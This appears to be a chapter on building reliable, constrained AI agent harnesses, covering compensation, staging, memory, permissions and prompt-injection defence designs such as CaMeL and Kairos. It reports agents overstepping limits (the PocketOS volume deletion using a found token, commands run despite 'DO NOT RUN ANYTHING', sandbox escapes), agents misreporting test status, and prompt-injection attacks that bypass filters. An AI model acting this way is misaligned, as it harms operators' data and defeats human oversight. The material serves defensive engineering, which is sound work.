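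A conventional program would have sent the same request both times, but a language model writes the request again each time and may word it differently. The harness should therefore create the key itself and tie it to the planned purchase, rather than calculate it from the wording of the request.

The same paper surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported related faults in all 12, including duplicate emails and card charges. One user of the coding tool Cursor found that undoing one agent's work also undid other agents' work. The survey counted reports, so it provides little evidence of how often these faults occur.

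Halfway through booking the trip, the agent has bought the flight but finds that every hotel near the client is full. The harness cannot erase the purchase, but the agent can cancel the ticket for a $50 fee. Cancelling is a *compensating action*, which offsets an earlier action without undoing it. For longer jobs, the harness can store a compensating action for each action it completes. If a later action fails, the harness carries out the stored compensating actions in reverse order. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method in 1987 and named it a *saga*.

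The order of the actions affects how much a failure costs. If the agent reserves a hotel with free cancellation first and buys the flight last, a failure partway through costs nothing. Compensation can also fail, for example if the airline's website is down, so the harness must be able to retry it, and the cancellation needs its own idempotency key.

The third technique, *staging*, stops some mistakes before they reach anyone. The agent prepares the reservation, the purchase and the email, but the harness holds all three in a queue. A check then compares the dates and adds up the price. If the agent has picked a hotel for the wrong week, the harness empties the queue before any money is spent. If the plan passes, the harness *commits* (releases the actions), sending the email only after both bookings have gone through.

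A drawback of staging is that the agent has to work without replies from the services it uses. It cannot put the hotel's confirmation number in the email before the hotel has issued one, and the fare may rise while the purchase waits. The airline may also refuse the sale after the hotel has accepted the booking, so the harness still needs idempotency keys and compensating actions.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) sets the goal of building idempotency keys and automatic compensation into the tools that agents share, so that the agent does not have to manage them. Its experiments used a data analysis system, so they offer no evidence of how well this would work for payments or bookings.

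For some actions, none of the three techniques works. Suppose the agent emails a hotel to ask about wheelchair access and includes the traveller's medical history. The harness cannot hold the email until the end of the task, because the agent needs the answer before it can book. A second email cannot make the staff forget what they have read, and a key would only prevent a duplicate. The techniques also fail when the agent publishes a password or deletes another company's only copy of its data, if the check before release misses the mistake or the agent needs the result to continue. For these actions, the system has to prevent the mistake by limiting what the agent can do or requiring a person's approval.

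### Staging a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages everything an agent does in a task. It intercepts each tool call and puts file changes in a shadow copy that only the agent can see. It holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox, each with an idempotency key. It also records which earlier results each action draws on. At the end, it checks the whole task and either copies the changes into the real files and releases the outbox, or discards both.

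Checking the whole task can expose problems that no single step reveals. Suppose an agent reads the logs of a failed server, writes a summary and posts it to the company's chat. Each step looks harmless, but the logs contain a password that the summary may reveal. A check that sees only the message could miss this, especially if the agent has rephrased the password's details, but Cordon's record connects the message to the logs.

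Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, and it stopped all 45 before the action took effect. Existing kinds of defence, such as sandboxes and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 and detected another 5 too late. The comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage, because the same team designed the workflows and tested nine kinds of defence separately on five risks each, while a company could combine several.

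The team also compared Cordon's rollback with Git, the program most programmers use to keep old versions of their files. They ran five prepared failures three times each. After Cordon's rollback, the task could continue in all 15 trials. After Git's ordinary commands for restoring files, it could continue in none, because Git ignores new files unless someone has told it to track them. Adding a command that deletes such files raised the number to 12. The other three trials involved a change in file permissions, which Git did not restore. A harness that relies on Git for its checkpoints may therefore return to a state that doesn't match any earlier one.

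Staging did not noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. When the testers approved every held action, the average risky task took 31 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 26. The main limit is that Cordon can hold back only what passes through it. A plug-in that contacts a server on its own may act before any check. After Cordon releases an action, it can only keep the records that someone would need to compensate for the action.

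### Resuming after a crash

A run can also stop because a computer fails or the harness crashes, even when nothing is wrong with the work. Returning to an old checkpoint would then throw away good steps. It is better to continue from where the run stopped, which requires a record that survives the crash.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosting service for agents does this. At first, the harness, the agent's files and the history of the run shared one *container*, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the whole run was lost. Anthropic then separated the three parts. The harness now writes every event to an *append-only log*, a record to which it adds entries without changing old ones. The service stores this log outside both the harness and the container.

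If the harness crashes, the service starts a new one, which fetches the log and resumes from the last event. If the container fails, the harness returns a failed tool call to the model. The model can then retry in a new container, which the service sets up from a standard recipe. The recipe restores only the starting conditions, so files that existed only in the failed container are lost unless they have a separate checkpoint.

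The log also keeps the full history when the harness shortens the context to fit the model's window. The harness can reread the events that led to an action even if they are no longer in the context. Notes that the agent writes for later sessions differ from the log because they contain only what the agent chooses to include.

Reading old results from the log is safe, but a crash can fall between an action and its entry. Suppose the harness records each outside action twice, once before sending the request and once after receiving the reply. After a crash in the middle of the flight purchase, the new harness finds one of three situations:

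| Entries in the log | What happened | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | It never sent the request | Let the agent continue |
| Request and reply | The airline answered | Use the recorded reply |
| Request only | Unknown | Find out before sending anything new |

If the harness does not know whether a booking went through, it can safely resend the request if the airline supports idempotency keys, or it can check with the airline whether the booking exists. Cordon does not resend an action that it may already have released unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. If a command was partly finished when the system crashed, Cordon leaves the decision to a person.

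## Memory kept outside the model

A new harness can resume a crashed run from its log, but the model keeps nothing between queries. It can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window. Anything else it needs has to be added to that window from *external memory*, the records kept outside it.

A context window has a fixed size, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Breunig (2025) noted in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* that many models already accepted up to a million tokens, but argued that filling the window does not produce better responses. Anthropic describes *context rot*, in which a model recalls information less accurately as its context grows. The size of the effect varies. In the running-total experiment, for example, length alone hardly affected the largest models.

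Long jobs also spread over several sessions, and each session starts with an empty context window. Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

Reading a note from external memory only adds text to the context, and the model may ignore that text. It does not return the files and the conversation to an earlier state, as restoring a checkpoint does.

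Memory also differs from training, which changes the model's parameters. A programmer can correct a false note in a minute, and the model will read the corrected version in its next session. There is no such simple way to correct a false belief the model acquired in training.

### What each form of memory loses

The usual response to a full context window is *compaction*. The model summarises the conversation so far, the harness replaces the older messages with the summary, and the agent carries on. Anthropic points out that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves.

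These losses add up because each new summary draws on the previous one. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

An agent can instead write *notes* to a file while the details are still in its context. OpenAI has added this to Codex, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows. A *task list* is a more rigid kind of note that records what remains to be done. A *version history*, such as Git's, contains every version of the files that the agent has saved to it, each with a short message. A *complete log*, like the one Anthropic's hosting service keeps, contains every event in the run.

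| Form | What the model can read later | What is missing | Can the loss be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary | Details left out of the summary | Only if the harness stored the original messages |
| Notes | Whatever the agent wrote down | Everything else | Only from a log |
| Task list | What is done and what remains | Reasons and failed attempts | Only from notes or a log |
| Version history | Saved versions of the files | Unsaved work and events outside the files | Only from a log or another backup |
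| Complete log | Any event it looks up | Events that the harness did not record | No, but recorded events stay available |

A full log preserves the most information, but it is useful only if the agent retrieves the relevant entries. An agent whose context no longer mentions an earlier failure has no reason to search for it. Short notes that point to entries in a full log would probably work better than either alone.

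### Anthropic's harness for multi-session coding

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a system that combines notes, a task list and a version history. The company's engineers had found that compaction was not enough when they asked an agent to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context partway through and left half-finished features with no explanation, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would see that some features worked and declare the whole job finished.

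The harness starts with an *initializer* session, which prepares the project for the sessions that follow. It creates four things:

- a feature list that expands the user's request, with over 200 entries for the copy of claude.ai, all marked as failing
- a progress file, in which each session records what it did
- a script that starts the program
- a Git repository with a first *commit*, or saved version

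Each entry in the feature list describes something a user can do and the steps for testing it. For example, one entry requires the "New Chat" button to open a new conversation that also appears in the sidebar.

Every later session is a *coding* session. It uses the same harness and tools as the initializer but has different opening instructions:

1. Check which folder it is in, then read the progress file and the recent commits.
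2. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that still fails.
3. Start the program and test its basic functions, so that it can repair anything the last session broke.
4. Build the chosen feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Mark the feature as passing, commit the work with a descriptive message and update the progress file.

Each part of the harness addresses a failure that the engineers had seen:

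| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent builds too much at once | One feature per session |
| It declares the project finished too early | A list in which unbuilt features remain marked as failing |
| It leaves bugs or unexplained work behind | Commits, progress notes and a test at the start of each session |
| It marks features as complete without proper testing | Browser tests before any change of status |
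| It spends time working out how to run the program | A ready-made start script |

The feature list is in JSON, a strict format made up of named fields. Anthropic chose it because the model was less likely to improperly change or overwrite JSON files than files in Markdown, a looser text format. The instructions describe deleting or editing tests as unacceptable and allow the agent to change only the field that records whether a feature passes. A stricter harness could compare the file before and after each session and reject any other change.

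A weakness of this design is that the agent decides for itself whether a feature passes. If its test misses a bug, the agent marks the feature as passing and works on a different one in the next session. For example, the agent could not see one kind of pop-up window in the browser, and features that relied on such windows tended to have more bugs.

Anthropic reports that working on one feature at a time was critical and that browser testing improved performance dramatically. But it gives no success rates and does not compare the full harness with versions that lack the progress file or the feature list. The design is a sensible response to failures the engineers observed, though the published evidence doesn't show how much each part contributes. Anthropic developed it for web applications and expects, but has not shown, that it will carry over to work such as scientific research or financial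 modelling.

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that agents still went off course over time on more complex tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the harness had to clear the entire context and start a new agent from a written handover. A newer model made this step unnecessary.

### Measured effects of memory

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) compares agents with and without memory. Copilot's agents store facts about a software project and read them in later tasks. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes into the project when it had memory and 83% when it did not. For the agent that reviews code, positive feedback was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both differences were highly statistically significant.

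This is good evidence that memory makes an agent more useful across many tasks in the same project. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because developers sometimes merge faulty code, and GitHub was evaluating its own product. It also gives little indication of whether memory helps an agent through a single very long task.

Learning from experience appears to be harder. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), researchers had agents play an obscure game called Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, with 21 objectives in each playthrough. The agents could keep notes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement with practice. When the researchers gave them a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice, the models achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They could make some use of good notes but did not write such notes themselves.

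Newer models gain more from repeated play. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares the scores of agents given ten playthroughs with those of agents given only two. In July 2026, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from it in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Agents in both groups had memory, since they could take notes and their harness compacted the context. The gain therefore reflects what notes and summaries together carried from one playthrough to the next.

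The same benchmark shows that the timing of compaction matters. Epoch AI ran five models with compaction at 250,000 tokens and again with compaction at about 90% of the maximum window:

| Model | Change in score with earlier compaction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points |

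GPT-5.5 completed almost three more objectives when given less of its history, while Claude Fable 5 completed two and a half fewer. The smaller differences may be noise. A company that changes models should test its compaction setting again, because the old setting may hurt the new model's performance.

Notes can also leave out a lot that a model could have used. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. According to ARC Prize, the first carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, while the second preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. Because both features changed together, the scores don't show which mattered more, but they suggest that the model's own notes were a poor substitute for its earlier reasoning.

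*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) examines how agents use memory without guidance in a long simulation. Each agent ran a vending machine with $500 in starting money and a daily fee of $2. It saw only the most recent part of its history, usually 30,000 tokens, but it also had a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a searchable archive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. One person who tried the task finished with $844.

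Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history and ran each setting five times. The agents with more history did worse, and those with less did not use the memory tools noticeably more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every simulated day but never read one back. No version of the experiment removed the memory tools, so the results do not show whether they helped.

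A full context window does not explain the failures either. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept making sales for 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its own did. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

The usual cause was a mistaken belief about the state of the business. The agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that day that the goods had arrived. When restocking failed, it tried to solve a problem that did not exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These are old models, and newer ones may avoid this mistake. Checking the inventory again later in the day would have corrected it, but a larger memory would not have.

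### False and stale notes

Suppose the billing agent wrongly writes in its progress file that the function it changed serves only monthly plans. In every later session, it treats the note as fact. In one session it skips testing yearly subscribers, and in another it deletes code for yearly plans because the code seems unused. Clearing the context can stop an agent's old mistakes from making new ones more likely, but it doesn't help here because the harness loads the note again.

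Agents do not reliably correct their own notes. Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, examined the board-game agents for Epoch AI in July 2026. It found that the agents' notes contained uncorrected contradictions and were often filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Generality Labs suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this by themselves, but that reason does not apply to a company that only wants good notes.

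The most useful protection is probably *provenance*, a record of where each fact came from. In GitHub's system, a memory consists of a fact, the reason it matters and citations to specific lines of code. For example, a memory can hold the rule that the same version number must appear in three files, with a citation to the line in each. GitHub instructs the agent to read the cited lines before using a memory, and to store a corrected version if the lines contradict it. If the lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent should store it again with a new date.

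GitHub tested this by adding false memories with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, though GitHub does not give the number of cases. These false memories were fairly easy to catch. The false billing note would be harder to catch if it cited the function itself, because nothing in the function mentions yearly plans and the citation would appear to support the note. To find the error, the agent would have to search for every other part of the program that uses the function.

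A true note can also become false later. If an agent stored one fact a day, and each fact had a 1% chance per day of going out of date, about 73% of the stored facts would be false after a year. Deleting each fact after 28 days would cut that share to about 12%, but the agent would still need to check a fact before relying on it.

The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, describes a 28-day limit of this kind for unused Copilot memories. The system may therefore delete a correct note about the year-end accounts months before anyone needs it. The documentation also advises against using this memory for the temporary status of a task. A progress file suits that purpose better because every session reads and updates it.

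An agent should not be able to edit some of the facts in its memory. According to the guide *Claude Managed Agents*, agents on Anthropic's hosting service can read and write to a memory store by default, but the guide recommends read-only access for reference material. On GitHub, memories can be created only through the actions of people who have permission to change the project, and agents can use them only within that project. Such restrictions also matter for security, because an attacker who gets an agent to save a false memory can influence later sessions that don't contain the original attack.

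A separate process can also maintain the memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced *dreaming*, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and updates the memories. A company can let these updates take effect automatically or review them first. Reviewing them seems wise when many agents share the same memory, since one false generalisation could affect all their work.

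When a fact can be tested, the harness can record it without relying on the agent's report. In the multi-session coding harness, for example, the software could run each feature's test and mark the feature as passing or failing.

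## Limiting what an agent is able to do

Anthropic's harness for multi-session coding relies on an instruction to stop the agent from deleting tests. An instruction is only text in the context window, so it makes a deletion less likely but can't prevent the model from requesting one. An *enforced limit* is a restriction in the surrounding software that holds whatever the model outputs. For example, if the agent's user account has no permission to change the test files, the operating system refuses the command.

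The difference between telling an agent not to do something and enforcing a limit matters most for rare and severe mistakes. Suppose an agent breaks the rule "never delete production data" in one out of every 10,000 tasks where deleting something looks like a quick fix. A company that gives its agents 50 such tasks a day can expect a deletion about every 200 days. An enforced limit that covers these deletions prevents all of them if it is set up correctly.

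Instructions are still worth including. They take almost no effort to write, and a rule such as "ask before doing anything you can't undo" can cover situations nobody foresaw. Software can enforce only what it can test, such as a file path, an account or an amount. But an instruction should not be the only protection if a single violation would be unacceptable.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote while the data was still missing. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a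 post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the main events.

The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) on Railway, which nobody had asked it to do. To get access, it searched for an API token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system did so immediately. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

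The volume held the production data and its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies, his customers, rebuild the bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message from 27 April in which Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data.

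When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation can be plausible and still have little to do with how it chose the action. But one rule it quoted shows a weakness of relying on instructions. The rule prohibited destructive Git commands that the user had not requested, and deleting a volume is not a Git command. Most programmers would understand that the rule's purpose covers databases too, but a model has to make that inference every time.

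The two companies disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and he wrote that every Railway token had full power over the company's API. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but that its setup process did not make the choice clear, and this token covered the whole account. Both may be largely right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit only where a token works, and he does not mention one that could manage domains but not delete volumes.

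Several limits could have broken the chain of events:

| What happened | Limit that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to delete a volume | A fixed set of tools without a delete operation or a command line |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox containing only the files for the task |
| The token worked on production | A token for the staging environment only |
| The token allowed deletion | A token for managing domains only |
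| Railway deleted the volume immediately | A delay, or a person's approval |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | A copy that the token could not reach |

The staging token is the least certain of these measures, because the agent's explanation doesn't make clear whether the two environments shared the volume. PocketOS could have restricted the agent's tools and files and kept its own backup elsewhere, but only Railway could have added a delay before deletion. Railway already delayed volume deletions made through its website by 48 hours. After the incident, it extended the delay to API requests and to backups.

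Without a delay before deletion, people could also lose data by mistake. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong production volume and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

A delay helps only if someone notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend would find out too late. Delays can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer called meirelon described deleting a volume repeatedly because the API reported success while the volume was still visible. An agent could easily make the same mistake if the API's reply does not mention the delay.

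Reports of similar accidents have continued. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered a claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season. Both outlets present these as allegations, and such stories don't show how often accidents happen.

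### Kinds of limit

*Least privilege* means granting a component only the permissions its task needs. This is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its actions as it goes. Developers may therefore grant every permission a future task could require, but it is safer to set permissions for each task. An agent correcting the layout of an invoice needs access to the code and a test database, but not to the payment system.

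A command line lets an agent do anything its user account allows. A narrow tool offers one operation with *typed arguments*, meaning each input must have a set form. A refund tool might accept only an existing order number and an amount of up to $50, and the harness would reject any other request. A developer can also remove a dangerous operation. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that version 8 of the database tool Prisma has no reset command because coding agents kept wiping production databases.

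Narrow tools are little protection if the agent has another route to the same result. Railway's own agent holds destructive operations until the user has reviewed them, but the PocketOS agent had a command line and a token, so it could send its request straight to the API.

Credentials should be short-lived as well as narrow, since a token that expires within an hour is useless to an agent that finds it months later. Railway's connection for AI tools works this way. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool can reach, and Railway issues a short-lived token that is never stored on the user's disk.

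A test environment needs its own credentials and data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but an agent working there could use a token that also gave access to production.

Caps on spending and on the rate of actions limit the damage even when no check can identify the wrong actions. If an agent can send at most 20 refunds an hour of up to $50 each, and someone notices a problem within three hours, the most it can lose is

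$50 × 20 × 3 = $3,000

Without the hourly cap, an agent stuck in a loop could send thousands of refunds that each comply with the $50 limit.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. It is often a container or a virtual machine with its own files and a blocked or filtered network connection. As Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kairos*, limits on an agent's declared tools do not cover a script that the agent writes and runs. A sandbox restricts that script too, because the script runs inside it. But a sandbox cannot protect anything it contains or stop the agent from misusing the access it has.

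### Credentials outside the sandbox

Anthropic's hosting service, Managed Agents, originally ran each agent in a single container that also held the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the credentials to start new sessions without restrictions.

Narrower tokens would have reduced this risk, but Anthropic was reluctant to rely on them. Its engineers reasoned that a narrow token is safe only if the model can't find a harmful use for it, and that this becomes less certain as models improve. Instead, they moved the credentials out of the sandbox in two ways.

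For code repositories, the service uses the access token during sandbox setup to copy the repository and configure the connection. The agent can then download and upload changes without handling the token. For other services, the access tokens are in a vault outside the sandbox. When the agent calls a tool, the request goes to a proxy program. The proxy identifies the session, fetches the right token from the vault and calls the outside service, so neither the model nor the harness ever has the token.

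Keeping a credential in a vault prevents an agent from stealing or reusing it, but the agent can still misuse the access it has. It can upload faulty code through the connection set up for it or call a permitted tool with the wrong arguments. The vault also doesn't protect another token that a programmer has left in the project's files, as happened at PocketOS.

### Separating untrusted text from the choice of actions

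An agent that reads emails, web pages or bug reports takes in text that anyone could have written. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in that text to make the agent act on the attacker's behalf. Telling the model to ignore such instructions may not work, because models don't reliably distinguish the user's wishes from other text they read.

Filters that look for suspicious text have a similar weakness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini. The filter blocked every attack from a standard set, but 28% succeeded after another model rewrote them in response to earlier results.

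Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build agents on this principle:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
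|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any untrusted text | Change the content of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about its own document |
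| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted text | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

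A user might ask an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. Under the second pattern, the plan has two actions, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry cannot add a third action or change the recipient, but can change what the email says.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with checks on data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the system, describes how it works:

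1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy and blocks the call if they conflict.

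The tags help when an attacker changes the data an agent uses without changing its plan. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to the client whose address is in the meeting notes, and an attacker has replaced the address. With only two separate models, the program would send the report to the attacker. With CaMeL, the tags show that the address came from an untrusted source and that its owner is not permitted to read the report, so a suitable policy blocks the email.

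Limiting an agent's actions does not guarantee a correct result. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, planted text cannot add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

A program can also reveal a secret without sending it. If it emails a supplier only when the confidential notes mention a merger, the supplier learns about the merger from receiving the email. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time with the normal policies, and never with a strict version that also tracks how data affects the program's choices.

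### The cost in completed tasks

Most of these studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work such as banking, email and travel booking. It measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many planted attacks succeed. The table gives results from *AgentSys* (2026) and *Kairos*, which used different models, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
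|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| *AgentSys* | CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| *AgentSys* | AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| *Kairos* | None | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| *Kairos* | Kairos, strict version | 42.7% | About 2.7% |
| *Kairos* | Kairos, full version | 85.1% | 2.7% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in the first study, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks as it did without CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Later tests mostly contradict this. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences, and CaMeL reduced task completion the most with four of their five models.

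One reason for the loss is that the planning model must write its program before seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL therefore needed a description of each tool's output format to achieve reasonable results. Writing these descriptions is a modest, one-time job. The more basic problem is that many tasks don't follow a fixed plan. In the billing repair, the agent could not know which file to edit until it had read the error message. Hempel and colleagues found that agents using defences with a fixed plan completed almost no open-ended tasks.

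For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model without tools convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions whose names have at most 30 characters. This leaves little room for an attack, but the coding agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

Kairos avoids fixing the agent's plan in advance by delaying decisions about some of its actions. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and a monitor outside the machine controls every file change and network request. The monitor applies a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations. It releases some actions, refuses others and holds the rest while the agent continues working.

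Suppose an online guide tells an agent setting up a project to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides do the same, so a monitor holds the script in a shadow copy of the files, as the staging system Cordon does. When the agent saves its work, the script tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor blocks the request, and a second model then reviews what happened and discards the script.

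The strict version refuses everything that the policy does not clearly allow. It completed about half as many tasks as the full version, with no measurable gain in security, so much of the work lost under strict limits seems to come from having to decide too early. The monitor adds only about two milliseconds to each operation, but it cannot delay a request when the agent needs the answer. The second model can also misjudge the actions it reviews, so Kairos guarantees only that nothing leaves the virtual machine without the monitor's release, not that each release is right.

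AgentSys and Kairos report tests run by their own designers, and AgentDojo's tasks are shorter and tidier than most real work. The results show that strong protection doesn't have to halve an agent's usefulness, though this may not hold for a company's own tasks.

This approach cannot make an agent both useful and safe on some tasks. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list from a website, the agent has to take its actions from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case in which CaMeL, with its policy checks off, was asked to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call each tool as the file instructed, so an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent. Ma and colleagues found that several defences stay safe on such requests because they mostly allow only tools that read data, which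 also prevents the agent from doing much of what the user asked.

An agent can also mistake a limit for a fault and try to repair it, as happened at PocketOS when a mismatched credential stopped the agent from continuing. A refusal should therefore include the reason and a way to ask for access. The system should also block other routes to the same result, in case the agent looks for one.

### Harmless actions that combine

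An agent may need to read customer records for one task and fetch web pages for another. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent leak the records by putting them in the address of a page it requests. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of permissions and 1,140 groups of three, so a company that reviews permissions one at a time will probably miss some dangerous combinations.

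Someone other than the agent may take the last action in a harmful sequence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding agent that needs confirmation to install packages. An attacker can make it add a line of code that uses a malicious package. When the program fails because the package is missing, the programmer installs it.

One remedy is to split the work so that no single run has every permission an attack would need. For instance, one agent could read customer records without internet access while another fetches web pages. Monitors that examine a whole sequence of actions before releasing its effects, such as Kairos and Cordon, can catch some of the remaining combinations, but only if the last harmful action passes through them.

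### Mistakes in the limits themselves

A limit protects only what its configuration covers. PocketOS had a token with far more power than its owner realised. In one test, CaMeL blocked every data attack with its strict settings but missed almost a quarter with its normal ones. Crane also mentions a bug in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to prevent an agent from changing anything until the user approves. In December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands, which Plan Mode failed to stop.

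Even companies that specialise in AI misconfigure sandboxes. In several cases in 2026, agents being tested by developers reached real systems outside their supposedly isolated environments, and some of those environments were misconfigured. A badly configured sandbox can be worse than none if people trust it and give the agent more dangerous tasks as a result.

Enforced limits are much easier to test than instructions. If an agent is told to follow a rule, even 300 independent runs without a violation would show only that it breaks the rule less than about 1% of the time. Ordinary software usually treats identical requests alike, so a single refusal is good evidence that it will refuse the same request again. A company can therefore try the forbidden actions with the agent's credentials, such as reaching an outside address from the sandbox or deleting a spare volume with the staging token.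 It could repeat these tests whenever the configuration changes.

Such tests cover only the ways around a limit that someone thought to try. A more capable model may find others, so the tester should also put each new model in an environment that contains nothing of value and give it a task it can complete only by getting around a limit.

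## Human review and approval

A refund tool can reject every request above $50, but it can't determine whether a customer deserves a $40 refund. A person often can, so many harnesses include an *approval gate*, where an action waits until a person allows it. The gate prevents damage only if that person catches the dangerous actions, and people who approve an agent's actions one at a time seem to miss most of them.

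### Five kinds of review

The programmer who asked for the billing repair could get involved at several points. She could approve the agent's plan before it edits anything, or approve each command as it works. She could read the finished edit before releasing it, or audit a sample of the agent's work weeks later. She could also leave the agent alone and just answer its questions.

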